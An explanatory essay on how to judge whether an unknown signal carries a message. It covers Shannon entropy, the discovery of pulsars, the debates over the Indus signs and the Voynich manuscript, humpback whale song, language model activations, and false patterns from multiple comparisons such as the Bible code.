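# Communicating with an unknown system and telling its messages from noise

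## What it means for a signal to be in an unknown code

A signal is in an unknown code when its receiver does not know the rules behind it. An archaeologist may hold a tablet in a script that nobody can read. A radio astronomer may record a train of pulses from an unidentified source, a biologist may listen to whales, and a doctor may look at the brain activity of a patient who cannot move or speak. Large AI models are a newer case, in which the signal is the numbers inside a trained system and sometimes the odd text it produces. Linguists, cryptographers, astronomers, biologists and computer scientists have each worked on part of the problem, and they sometimes use different words for the same things.

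### Terms

In ordinary communication, both parties know the code. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* divides a communication system into five parts: an information source that produces a message, a transmitter that turns it into a signal, a channel that carries the signal, a receiver that turns the signal back into the message, and the message's destination. In telegraphy, the transmitter turns letters into dots, dashes and spaces, and a clerk at the far end turns them back using the same table as the sender. Without the table, the clerk would receive the same marks but could not turn them into letters.

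Shannon could assume that a signal had a sender, but someone facing an unknown source cannot, and so needs wider definitions. A *signal* is any observable sequence or state that might carry information. A row of scratches on an old bone is a signal in this sense, even if they turn out to be from a butcher's knife. A *code* is a rule that pairs signs with what they stand for, as Morse code pairs a dot with the letter E. A *protocol* is an agreed code plus agreed rules for taking turns and responding. Two radio operators who know that "over" means "your turn" have a protocol, while a person who finds a Morse tape in an attic has at most a code.

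A *message* is a signal produced, by intention or by selection, because of what it conveys to a receiver. A telegram is a message by intention. Wasps don't intend their stripes as a warning, but the stripes are a message by selection because wasps whose stripes warned off birds left more offspring. A neighbour may infer from chimney smoke that somebody is at home, but the smoke is not a message, because the fire would produce it even if there were no neighbour.

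*Noise* is variation that carries no information about the receiver's question, so the same variation can be noise for one person and data for another. In his Nobel lecture, *Pulsars and High Density Physics* (1974), the radio astronomer Antony Hewish described how distant radio sources twinkle because clouds of plasma (electrically charged gas) lie between them and the Earth. The twinkling is noise for an astronomer measuring a source's brightness, but Hewish used it to track the solar wind.

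*Structure* is any departure from what independent, equally likely signs would give. English has a great deal of it, since E occurs more often than Q and the pair TH more often than XP. An *artefact* is a pattern that the instrument, the analysis or the search created, rather than the source. In an example from Hewish's lecture, a radio source seemed to shift its position by up to 90 seconds of right ascension (the celestial counterpart of longitude, measured in units of time). When he reanalysed the records, the position was constant. Changes in the source's brightness had produced the apparent movement.

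### Four questions

Anyone who wants to interpret an unknown signal has four questions to answer:

1. Does the signal have structure beyond what chance would give?
2. Is it a message?
3. What does it say?
4. Is the meaning in the signal, or does the reader supply it?

A pattern in the scratches on a bone does not establish that they are a record, or what they record. Suppose the scratches come in groups of seven. That would be unlikely if they had fallen at random, but a tool with seven teeth would explain it as well as a scribe would. If a person did cut them as a record, they could stand for days, animals or debts. A reader who already believes they are a lunar calendar can usually find a way to add the groups up to 29.

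It isn't always necessary to establish that a signal contains a message before trying to read it. A really convincing reading is itself evidence of a message, and decipherers have often argued this way. The argument works only if the decipherer found the reading in the signal rather than imposing it.

### Entropy and redundancy

Structure is the part of the problem that mathematics handles best. Shannon's measure is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about the next sign. For signs that occur independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

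H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A rare sign removes more uncertainty when it appears than a common one does, and the formula averages over all the signs according to how often each occurs. Shannon worked an example with four signs:

| Sign | Probability | Bits when it occurs | Contribution to H | Binary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
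| B | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 111 |

The contributions add up to an entropy of 1.75 bits per sign. The maximum for four signs is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which occurs when all four are equally likely. *Redundancy* is how far the entropy falls below that maximum. Here it is 0.25 bits per sign, or one eighth as a fraction of the maximum, which is how Shannon expressed it.

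Shannon required three things of a measure of uncertainty. It should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of signs when all are equally likely, and give the same total when one choice is split into several smaller ones. He proved that only this formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit. The example shows how the last requirement works. The first choice is whether the sign is A. The chance is even, so this choice contributes one bit. Half the time a second even choice is needed, between B and the remaining two signs, and a quarter of the time there is a third, between C and D. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4, again 1.75 bits.

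The frequencies of single signs do not capture all of a signal's structure. The sequence ABABABAB uses its two signs equally often, so its entropy based on frequencies alone is the full one bit per sign, yet anyone who has seen a few letters can predict the rest. Shannon therefore also defined entropy given the preceding signs, which is zero for this sequence. He estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant when patterns of up to about eight letters are included. One way to check such a figure is to delete letters from a passage and have someone restore them. If the person can do it with half the letters gone, the redundancy must exceed 50%.

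The last column of the table gives short codes to common signs and longer ones to rare signs. It uses 1.75 binary digits per sign on average, exactly the entropy. The resulting stream contains equal proportions of zeros and ones and has no redundancy, so it looks like a record of coin tosses to a person without the table. A signal with no detectable structure may therefore still be an efficiently encoded message.

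Shannon's treatment of noise also shows why anyone who judges a proposed decipherment by counting its successes needs to know how many luck alone would have given. If a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong, it transmits information at about 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise is so bad that the digits received have no connection with those sent, about half will still match by luck, but the true rate is zero.

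None of these quantities has anything to do with meaning. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". He cared instead that the message is selected from a set of possible messages and that the system must work for all of them. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, an explanation of Shannon's theory for a wider audience, pointed out that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. He added that the engineering side might still have some bearing on the semantic side. An unknown code is harder to deal with because the decipherer usually has to guess the set of possible messages, which a telegraph engineer knows in advance.

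### The first pulsar

A signal can be highly structured without being a message. In July 1967 Hewish's group at Cambridge began to survey the sky with a new radio telescope of more than 2,000 antennas. His graduate student Jocelyn Bell, later Bell Burnell, analysed by hand the 96 feet of chart paper it produced each day. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Bell Burnell (1979) recalled that after six or eight weeks she noticed a bit of "scruff" on the charts. It did not look quite like a twinkling radio source or man-made interference, and it recurred in the same patch of sky. At the end of November she captured it on a faster recorder and saw evenly spaced pulses about one and a third seconds apart.

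*Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source* (Hewish, Bell and colleagues, 1968) reported radio pulses with a period of 1.3372795 seconds, constant to better than one part in ten million. Chance does not produce such regularity, so the question was what had caused it. Hewish could not at first believe that a natural source would behave this way, and he asked other observatories whether their equipment might be responsible. The source crossed the sky about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do, which made ordinary local interference unlikely. The group also ruled out radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in peculiar orbits and a large corrugated metal building just south of the telescope. Two colleagues then detected the pulses with a different telescope and separate receivers, which ruled out an artefact of the instrument. The lower frequencies in each pulse arrived slightly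 later than the higher ones, as they would after travelling far through thin interstellar gas, and the size of the delay suggested a distance of about 65 parsecs, a little over 200 light years.

That left the possibility of a transmitter on a planet, which the group could test. A planet moves towards and then away from the Earth as it circles its star, so the pulses should arrive slightly closer together for part of its year and slightly further apart for the rest. The timings did shift this way, but the Earth's own motion around the Sun accounted for all of it. Just before Christmas, Bell found a second source in a different part of the sky, with pulses 1.2 seconds apart, and two more followed. She thought it very unlikely that two civilizations would pick the same improbable frequency, and the same time, to signal to the same planet.

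Strictly, neither result excludes a sender. The timing test counts against a transmitter on a planet that moves much as the Earth does, but not against a beacon drifting in space. The astronomer Thomas Gold proposed the explanation that settled the question. He suggested that the pulses came from rotating neutron stars, which are collapsed stars only about 10 km in radius, and predicted that the period would slowly lengthen. Astronomers soon found a pulsar in the Crab Nebula whose period was lengthening. By 1974 they had charted more than 130 pulsars, and Hewish called the evidence for the "lighthouse" model overwhelming. The pulses are a highly structured signal but not a message, because a neutron star does not spin in order to inform anyone.

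The source's nickname, LGM-1, for "little green men", makes the group sound more credulous than it was. NRAO's *Tick Tock, Pulsating Star* describes the name as a joke between Hewish and Bell, and Bell later told Sky & Telescope that it "wasn't serious" and that they had needed a shorthand.

Entropy helps explain why the regularity was a weak clue. If the listener can use each pulse to predict exactly when the next will come, the timing has almost no entropy and can convey almost nothing except that the source exists. Any richer message would have to be in whatever varied. The strength of the pulses varied irregularly from second to second and from day to day. Hewish and colleagues checked half an hour of this variation for cycles lasting a few minutes and found nothing significant.

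### One-way and two-way cases

The Cambridge group could listen to the source but could not question it, because at 65 parsecs a question and its answer would take more than 400 years. Someone studying an undeciphered script cannot question the writer either, because the writer is dead. When communication is one-way, the receiver can collect more of the signal, study where it came from, and test a reading on material that was not used to develop that reading.

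An animal, a conscious patient or a running computer program can respond, so the receiver can also send something and see whether the reply depends on it. A parrot that says "hello" every morning at eight may sound identical on a recording to one that says it when someone enters the room, but a visitor who comes in at noon can tell them apart. However, the two parties now influence each other. The parrot may learn what pleases the visitor, or the visitor may give away the expected answer without noticing.

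### Language models

A *language model* is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings, trained to predict text. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and repeats. Training runs the model on enormous amounts of writing and adjusts its settings, often billions of them, to raise the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually came next.

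Shannon did something similar by hand in 1948. To imitate English, he opened a book at random, chose a letter, turned to another page, read until he met that letter again and wrote down the one after it. When he used words instead of letters, the method produced "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he judged not at all unreasonable. His result shows that text can have much of the structure of a language even when nobody has composed it to say anything. We can infer little from it about what present-day models can do, because they take account of far more context than a single preceding word.

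Prediction is usually only the first stage of training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. If the score depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly require this text to mean what an English reader takes it to mean.

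The model's internal states are harder to interpret than its text because they are signals in no known code. While the model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. An *activation* is the list at one point for one input. For the word "bank" in a sentence about rivers, the list might begin 0.2, −1.3, 0.7, and in a sentence about loans it might begin differently. Engineers can read these numbers exactly, and the numbers carry information, since the later layers calculate the output from them. But there is no table of what they stand for. A programmer who stores a temperature in a file decides which number means which temperature, whereas nobody decided what the numbers in an activation mean. They result from training, which made many small adjustments to the network that improved its predictions. If engineers train the same design again from a different random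 starting point, the same sentence will generally produce different numbers, so a table worked out for one model can't just be reused for another.

Researchers often study a network's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. A researcher might record the activations for several thousand sentences, half French and half English, train the probe to separate the two, and then test it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about which language a sentence is in. This shows that the activations have structure related to a property the researcher chose beforehand, but not whether the network uses that information.

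Activations are arguably messages by selection, because training kept the numbers that were useful to the later layers. The receiver would then be the rest of the network, and a person who reads the activations would be an eavesdropper. Unlike the reader of a clay tablet, though, an engineer can run the model again on the same sentence, change one word, or overwrite some of the numbers, and see what happens to the output.

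## What statistics can show about a sequence of unknown signs

Someone with a long text in an unknown script can count its signs to work out which are common, which tend to follow which, and how much of the text repeats. These counts are a good way to find structure but a much weaker guide to whether a sequence is language, because many things that are not language have the same kinds of structure, and some messages have none that an outsider could find.

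### What the measures detect

ABABABAB and a record of coin tosses have the same single-sign entropy, one bit. They differ in *conditional entropy*, the average uncertainty about the next sign for someone who has just seen the previous one:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x)

Here p(x, y) is the share of neighbouring pairs that consist of x and then y, and p(y|x) is how often an x is followed by y. In ABABABAB, B always follows A and A always follows B, so p(y|x) is 1 for every pair that occurs, its logarithm is 0, and the conditional entropy is 0. In fair coin tosses, heads and tails are equally likely whatever came before, so the conditional entropy is one bit. For a two-sign sequence that switches signs three times out of four, it is about 0.81 bits.

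This calculation takes account of only one previous sign. In AABBAABB, the sign after an A is A half the time and B half the time, so the conditional entropy is one bit even though the pattern is perfectly regular. It drops to zero if the calculation uses the previous two signs. But using more previous signs requires more text. A script of 400 signs has 160,000 possible pairs and 64 million possible groups of three, and an archaeologist may have only a few thousand signs to count.

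*Zipf's law*, named after the linguist George Zipf, relates a word's frequency to its rank. In a long English text, the second most common word occurs roughly half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. In general, the frequency of the word at rank r is close to a constant divided by rᵃ, with a near 1, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The fit depends only on how often each word occurs, so shuffling all the words of a novel would not change it.

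The most general measure of structure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given sequence. A million alternating As and Bs need only a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly need one about as long as the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in 500 binary sequences of a given length can be printed by a program at least ten digits shorter than the sequence itself. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a sequence that compresses well.

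No program can calculate this quantity for every sequence. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first sequence with a complexity above a million digits. That sequence would then have a short description, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers use ordinary compression software, which shortens repeated passages and gives shorter codes to common signs. A file that shrinks has structure, but a file that doesn't shrink may still have structure that the software cannot exploit, as the digits of π do.

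| Binary sequence | Entropy of single signs | Conditional entropy | Ordinary compression | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB… | 1 bit | 0 bits | Shrinks greatly | Very short |
| AABBAABB… | 1 bit | 1 bit | Shrinks greatly | Very short |
| Digits of π in binary | About 1 bit | About 1 bit | Does not shrink | Short |
| Coin tosses | 1 bit | 1 bit | Does not shrink | About as long as the sequence |

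### Structure without language, and messages without structure

The psychologist George Miller showed in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence* (1957) that random typing nearly reproduces Zipf's law, which had once looked like a sign of something special about language. Suppose a monkey has a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar and hits all 27 keys equally often, and a word is whatever appears between two spaces. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, since the monkey has to hit one more right key. It also multiplies the number of possible words by 26, which pushes longer words down the ranking by about that factor. So each time the rank grows 26-fold, the frequency falls 27-fold, which gives Zipf's law with an exponent of log 27 / log 26, or about 1.01.

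Wentian Li, in *Random Texts Exhibit Zipf's-Law-Like Word Frequency Distribution* (1992), traced Zipf's pattern in random text largely to the ranking itself, which turns a steep fall in frequency with word length into a much gentler fall with rank. A straight line on Zipf's graph is therefore not enough to show that a text was meant to say something. Randomly typed text is still easy to tell from English in other ways. All its two-letter words are equally common, whereas in English "of" is far more common than "ox".

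It is also easy to make a meaningful message look like noise. In a *one-time pad*, the sender and receiver share a secret key of random binary digits as long as the message. The sender flips each digit of the message where the key has a 1. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 cannot exclude any four-digit message. For example, the message 0000 with the key 1101 would have given the same result. The encrypted text has the statistics of coin tosses even when the message is plain English.

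A message can look like noise even when the sender isn't hiding anything. An efficient code, like Shannon's in the four-sign example, removes the redundancy that an outsider would detect. *The Physical Limits of Communication* (2004), by Michael Lachmann, M. E. J. Newman and Cristopher Moore, shows that if a sender packs as much information as possible into electromagnetic radiation, a receiver who does not know the code cannot distinguish the transmission from the glow of a warm object. An astronomer who searches for structure could therefore miss a very efficient transmitter and find only senders who leave some redundancy in their signals, perhaps deliberately.

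### The Indus signs

The Indus civilisation flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE in what is now eastern Pakistan and north-western India. It left roughly 4,000 inscriptions on seals, small tablets, pottery and tools. The inscriptions use about 400 different signs. They average only about five signs each, and the longest on a single surface has 17. For more than a century, most scholars assumed the signs were writing. In *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis*, Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2004) argued that the signs were emblems with religious, political and social uses and did not encode speech.

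The archaeological part of the case was that over some 700 years the inscriptions never grew longer or developed the flowing forms that frequent writing tends to produce, and that excavators had found no pens, styluses or ink pots. The statistical part was that signs seldom repeat within an inscription, and the longest has 17 signs, all different. Defenders usually explained the lack of long texts by saying that they had been written on perishable materials, now lost. Several specialists, including Asko Parpola, a leading authority on the signs, published detailed rebuttals.

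In *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2009) used conditional entropy to compare 1,548 lines of Indus text, containing 7,000 sign occurrences, with Sumerian, Old Tamil, Sanskrit and English. They also created two artificial systems, one in which any sign was equally likely to follow any other and one in which each sign had a single fixed successor. The conditional entropy of the languages and the Indus signs fell between these extremes, with the Indus signs closest to Sumerian and Old Tamil. DNA and protein sequences had higher conditional entropy, and a Fortran program had lower. Rao and colleagues concluded that the result increased the probability that the signs represent language.

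In *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices* (2010), Sproat objected to the choice of comparisons, arguing that probably no useful symbol system had ever resembled either artificial extreme. If every sign had a fixed successor, the second sign would add nothing to the first. Nor would all signs be equally common, since symbols stand for things and some things come up more often than others. Sproat then generated random text in which each sign was independent of the one before but some signs were much more common than others, as in Zipf's law. Its entropy curve closely matched the one that Rao and colleagues had obtained for the Indus signs.

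A sequence can have an intermediate conditional entropy just because some signs are more common than others, even if no rules govern their order. When signs are independent, knowing the previous sign doesn't help in guessing the next, so the conditional entropy equals the entropy of single signs. If a few signs are very common, that entropy is well below the maximum.

The Indus signs themselves do have some order. Rao and colleagues had calculated that guessing a sign without context was as uncertain as choosing among 69 equally likely signs, and that knowing the previous sign cut this to about 27. Sproat agreed that the signs were not random and said that scholars had known this for decades. They disagreed over whether this kind of order is evidence of language.

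In *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010) replied that they had offered entropy as one clue among several, not as proof, and that nobody could prove either view without a decipherment. Among the other clues, the texts run in lines and have a usual direction, some signs carry added marks, some prefer the beginning or end of a text, and the sign frequencies fit a version of Zipf's law. The signs also appear on many kinds of object, and inscriptions found in Mesopotamia and around the Persian Gulf put the familiar signs in an unusual order, perhaps because they recorded a different language. Rao and colleagues compared their method to glimpsing stripes in a jungle, which should make one more confident that a tiger is there, even though zebras also have stripes.

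How much the stripes should count depends on what else in the jungle is striped. In the language of probability:

odds of writing after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if writing) / P(evidence if not writing)

Suppose 95% of scripts have a conditional entropy in the observed range. If only 10% of other symbol systems do, finding the Indus signs in that range multiplies the odds that they are writing by 9.5. If 95% of other systems do too, the odds do not change. Rao and colleagues wrote out only the part of the calculation that assumes the signs are writing. DNA and Fortran are poor guides to the missing part because nobody proposes that the seals carried either.

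Sproat conceded in his *Reply to Rao et al. and Lee et al* that Rao and colleagues had not claimed entropy was enough to show that signs are writing. But he pointed out that the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones, which scholars know were not writing, share most of the properties Rao and colleagues listed. The symbols often run in lines, have a direction and a preferred order, join together and have Zipf-like frequencies. He gave no parallel for the Indus inscriptions found abroad, which order their signs differently, although emblems might also follow different customs in different places.

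Sproat's *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014) provided the larger collection of real symbol systems that the argument needed. He compared fourteen writing systems with seven nonlinguistic systems, including totem poles, the symbols of Mesopotamian gods, Pennsylvania German barn decorations and the icons in five-day weather forecasts. The conditional entropies of the two groups were thoroughly mixed. The symbols of the gods, which Rao and colleagues had expected to be rigidly ordered, had the highest conditional entropy, and Chinese had the lowest. The entropy of longer blocks, up to six signs, did not separate the groups either. Sproat's random imitation of the Indus signs had block entropies only slightly above those of some genuine scripts, although Rao and colleagues had argued that random text would fail this longer test.

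He also questioned the DNA comparison. DNA looks almost random when the unit is one of its four bases, but he argued that its information lies in much longer sequences. Analysing it base by base, in his view, was like analysing English through the ones and zeros of a computer file. The same problem arises with any unknown signal, because the analyst has to decide what counts as one sign before counting anything.

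One new measure did much better. A row of Boy Scout merit badges might have Zipf-like frequencies, but no badge would occur twice, because nobody earns the same one again. Language constantly repeats its elements, usually with others in between. Sproat counted the repeated signs within each text and calculated what share of them came right next to a sign they repeated. AABACDB has three repeats, one of them adjacent, so its share is 0.33. The share was 0.035 for English letters and 0.86 for the barn decorations. It was 0.58 for the Indus signs, which placed them among the non-linguistic systems on this measure.

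Sproat then trained 100 simple classifiers on different selections of the systems, using this measure and others, and 98 of them classified the Indus signs as non-linguistic. On average, the classifiers got 80% of unseen systems right, compared with 66% for always guessing "writing". However, the two most useful measures depended partly on the length of the texts. Sumerian, which is certainly a script, had a repetition score of 0.67 because the collection divided it into short pieces, and 92 of the classifiers in a further test misclassified it. When Sproat calculated repetition on texts cut to six signs, 85 classifiers still classified the Indus signs as non-linguistic, but those 85 averaged only 63% on unseen systems, which is worse than always guessing "writing".

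Sproat acknowledged the effect of length but considered length itself relevant. He argued that a system people used for seven centuries without ever writing anything long is a doubtful candidate for a script. This argument is reasonable, but it is mainly the 2004 archaeological argument expressed in numbers. It is also stronger against a general-purpose script than against one used only for names or titles on seals.

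The same study tested a method that Rob Lee, Philip Jonathan and Pauline Ziman had used in 2010 to classify the carved symbols of the Picts, an early people of Scotland, as writing. The method labelled the barn decorations as letters and the symbols of the gods as syllables. Sproat says that Lee and colleagues had already accepted an earlier result of this kind by adopting a wider definition of writing that includes any set of marks with agreed meanings. Under that definition, the question of whether the Pictish symbols are writing is more or less settled from the start, since nobody doubted that they meant something.

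*On statistical measures and ancient writing systems* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2015) was a joint reply from the two groups Sproat had criticised. They accused him of misunderstanding their approach and selecting results to suit a viewpoint, and they stood by their findings. They added that his entropy results seemed to favour the case for Indus writing. But totem poles and weather icons fall within the range expected of a script, just as the Indus signs do, so this result should hardly change the odds that the signs are writing. Sproat's own statistics do not prove that they are not. He named three things that could establish that the signs were writing: a decipherment that persuades a wide range of scholars, objects from an active literate culture, or a text that is either long or accompanied by a parallel text in a known script.

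### The Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript, a 15th-century illustrated book now at Yale, is written in a script found nowhere else and is long enough for statistical study. Its text follows Zipf's law fairly well, and some words cluster in particular sections as if the subject had changed. But neighbouring words are often nearly identical, and each character is unusually easy to predict from the one before. Lindemann and Bowern (2020) studied this predictability in *Character Entropy in Modern and Historical Texts*, using 294 language samples from Wikipedia as well as historical texts. Some researchers have proposed that the manuscript is in a natural language, others that it is in cipher or meaningless.

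Some researchers argued that the Voynich text was too regular to be meaningless. This assumes that a forger's nonsense would look random. Gaskell and Bowern, in *Gibberish after all?* (2022), tested the assumption by asking 42 volunteers, mostly Yale students, to write up to three pages in an invented language that meant nothing but looked real. They calculated 42 statistics for these samples, for 75 meaningful texts and for five versions of the Voynich text, since scholars disagree about which of its marks count as single characters. The volunteers' writing was the *null model*, a source that is known to lack the property being tested for (here, meaning) and is analyzed in the same way for comparison.

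The invented texts were far from random, and collectively they could match meaningful writing on every statistic. But on average they repeated words and characters more often, were easier to compress and fitted Zipf's law less well. The Voynich text shared most of these tendencies. It also tends to group long words together and short words together, whereas most languages alternate them. Some volunteers explained that this happened in their own texts because they noticed they had written a series of long words and then corrected themselves with a series of short ones.

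A classifier put all five versions of the Voynich text closer to the invented texts than to the meaningful ones, though with low confidence. On the individual statistics, the manuscript plausibly resembled invented text on 41 and meaningful text on 38. The difference is small, and a match counted as plausible if as little as 5% of one group's estimated distribution fell within the central range of the other. Gaskell and Bowern removed an argument that the manuscript could not be gibberish, but they did not claim to have proved that it is.

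Unusual statistics do not exclude a cipher either. In the companion study *Enciphered after all?* (2022), Bowern and Gaskell altered texts in 22 ways and recalculated the same measures. One method added a B after every letter, which halves the new information per character because every second character is certain to be B. For similar reasons, replacing single letters with pairs could lower the conditional entropy of Latin to the level of the Voynich manuscript. But none of the 22 methods matched the manuscript on every measure, and several of the closest destroyed information, for instance by removing the vowels, so a reader could not reliably have recovered the original.

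*The Naibbe Cipher* (Michael Greshko, 2025) describes a way to encrypt Latin or Italian text as Voynich-like words. The person encrypting splits the text into single letters and pairs of letters, then replaces each piece with a word from one of several tables, using playing cards to choose the table. Someone in the 15th century could have done this by hand, and anyone with the tables can recover the original text. The encrypted text reproduces many of the Voynich manuscript's main statistics at once. Greshko presented this as evidence that the cipher explanation remains possible, not as the solution. He designed the cipher to imitate the manuscript, so the resemblance is not evidence that anyone used it.

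Invented text and the Naibbe cipher can fit the same data because most of the statistics describe how words are built and how often they recur. A volunteer who keeps altering words from a few lines back produces many similar words from a small stock of parts, and so does a cipher that takes its words from fixed tables. In both cases the characters become predictable and a few words become very common. These counts change little whether or not the text encodes a Latin sentence. By the odds rule, if both explanations predict the statistics about equally well, the statistics give no reason to prefer either.

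Patterns across many pages might better distinguish a hoax from a cipher. Gaskell and Bowern called the clustering of words in particular sections a serious challenge to the hoax explanation, but their samples were too short to test this. One volunteer, however, captioned a drawing "pitshol" and kept using the word in the surrounding paragraphs, so an invented text can acquire something like a topic. The clusters do not automatically favour the Naibbe cipher either, because each of its words stands for only one or two letters, and a chapter about plants uses much the same letters as one about stars.

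Other comparisons suggest different conclusions. *Crux of the MATTR* (Lindemann, 2022) compared the Voynich manuscript's word statistics with those of 160 modern languages and concluded that the text probably encodes meaningful language. *Fingerprinting Gibberish* (Boxer) found important similarities between the manuscript and "Enochian", the supposed language of angels that John Dee and Edward Kelley wrote down in the 16th century. Only a successful decipherment would show that the manuscript contains a message, and no statistic could rule one out, because a real message might be hidden among meaningless filler.

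### Humpback whale song

Male humpback whales sing long songs made of repeated phrases. Males in the same population sing much the same song, which changes over the years as they learn from one another. In *Whale Song Shows Language-Like Statistical Structure* (2025), Inbal Arnon, Simon Kirby and colleagues analysed eight years of recordings and reported that the frequencies of the song's parts follow a Zipf-like distribution.

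Arnon and colleagues first had to divide sequences of whale sounds into segments, because the sequences have no marked boundaries like the spaces between written words. They borrowed an idea from research on how infants divide up speech. In "pretty baby", the sound "ty" follows "pre" fairly reliably, but many different sounds can follow "pretty". An infant can therefore guess that a word ends where the next sound becomes hard to predict. The researchers placed a boundary wherever the next whale sound was relatively unexpected, then counted how often each segment occurred. A few segments were very common and many were rare, much as with words.

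The monkey at the keyboard is one reason not to treat these segments as words. Another is that the units, and so their frequencies, depend partly on how the song is divided. Comparing the song with a shuffled version would not fully remove this doubt, because shuffling destroys the repeated phrases along with any other order. A stricter test would compare it with a sequence that has the same kind of repetition but does not otherwise resemble language, perhaps a piece of music. Even if the segment frequencies perfectly matched those of words, that would not show that the segments work as words. For that, researchers would need evidence that whales use different segments in different circumstances, or that listeners respond to them differently.

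Arnon and colleagues proposed that the pattern arises because individuals learn both songs and languages from one another. Recognisable parts with uneven frequencies are easier to learn, so they should become more common over many generations of learners. This would explain the resemblance between whale song and language whether or not the song has meaning, and Arnon and colleagues did not claim to have found any.

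## Patterns produced by the search or the instrument

A pattern that would be surprising in a single test may be unremarkable after a long search. People who work on an unknown signal try many alphabets, languages, starting points and ways of dividing up the signs, and each attempt makes it more likely that something will look meaningful by chance. The equipment can also produce patterns, and these artefacts may easily pass a statistical test because they really are in the data.

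### How a search creates hits

A test at the 5% level gives a positive result 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. Suppose a decipherer tries 200 readings of a meaningless text and tests each one at this level. On average, ten will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. A decipherer who publishes the best reading without mentioning the other 199 will appear to have good evidence.

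Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold for the *p-value* by the number of tests. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is nothing to find. With 200 tests and an original threshold of 0.05, a p-value has to be 0.00025 or lower to count, and the chance of even one false hit is then at most 5%. An equivalent method is to multiply the lowest p-value by the number of tests and compare the result with the original threshold. With either method, a real but weak pattern may miss the threshold.

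Even a single test can mislead when messages are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 signals is a message, and a test detects 90% of messages but gives a false alarm for 5% of other signals. Out of 100,000 signals, 90 of the 100 messages test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 other signals. Only 90 of the 5,085 positive results, or about 1.8%, are messages. The odds rule used for the Indus signs gives the same answer. The odds start at 1 to 999, and a positive result multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, which makes them 18 to 999.

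A second positive test with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 18 again and raise the probability to about 24%, and a third would raise it to 85%. This calculation holds only if the tests' errors are independent. If a faulty cable caused the first false alarm, measuring again through the same cable adds almost no evidence.

### The Bible code

In 1994, Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg reported in the journal *Statistical Science* that the Hebrew text of Genesis contained hidden information about rabbis who lived long after it was written. They looked for words spelled by evenly spaced letters. In English, for example, every second letter of "the cat", starting with the first, spells "tea". Witztum and colleagues accepted that any long text contains many such words, but claimed that in Genesis the hidden words for related things were unusually close together when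 the text was wrapped around a cylinder.

They tested this on 32 famous rabbis by measuring how close each rabbi's names were to his dates of birth or death. They then shuffled the dates among the rabbis a million times. On the best of their four measures, only about four shuffles in a million did as well as the true dates. They multiplied this by four to account for using four measures (the Bonferroni correction), which gave about 1 in 60,000. The journal's editors presented the paper as a "challenging puzzle". According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (1999), the editors did not intend to endorse it scientifically, but it became the basis of a best-selling book by Michael Drosnin.

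The correction covered the four measures but not the choices that Witztum and colleagues had made earlier. *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) points out that Hebrew writers refer to a famous rabbi by many names, nicknames and acronyms, often with several spellings, and that the list used far fewer than half of them. There are also at least eight ways to write a day and month in Hebrew. Witztum and colleagues used three, and the other five performed far worse. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most changed the result from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

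Witztum and colleagues seem to have had only a partial answer to this objection. They had already tried the method on 34 other rabbis, and they drew up the list of 32 after the statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a fresh sample. Many of the rules were therefore already fixed, but the choice of names was still largely open.

To find out how much this freedom mattered, McKay and colleagues made their own list of names for the 32 rabbis. They kept 83 of the original names, removed 20 and added 29, and defended each change as correct or no more doubtful than a similar choice in the original. They tested the list on the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, using as many letters as Genesis has. The list gave a result of one in a million there, but nothing interesting in Genesis. Witztum objected that the new list broke rules the original had followed. McKay and colleagues replied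 that most of these rules had first appeared in a letter written nine or ten years after the original lists.

The *War and Peace* experiment shows that choosing names could have produced the Genesis result, but not that it did. McKay and colleagues therefore varied many small details of the original experiment, such as the date forms and the formula for distance. Most variations weakened the result. They took this as strong evidence that the experiment had been tuned towards success, but did not speculate about how or put a probability on it. A lucky result would also tend to weaken when the method was varied, so this evidence counts more clearly against a real code than for tuning.

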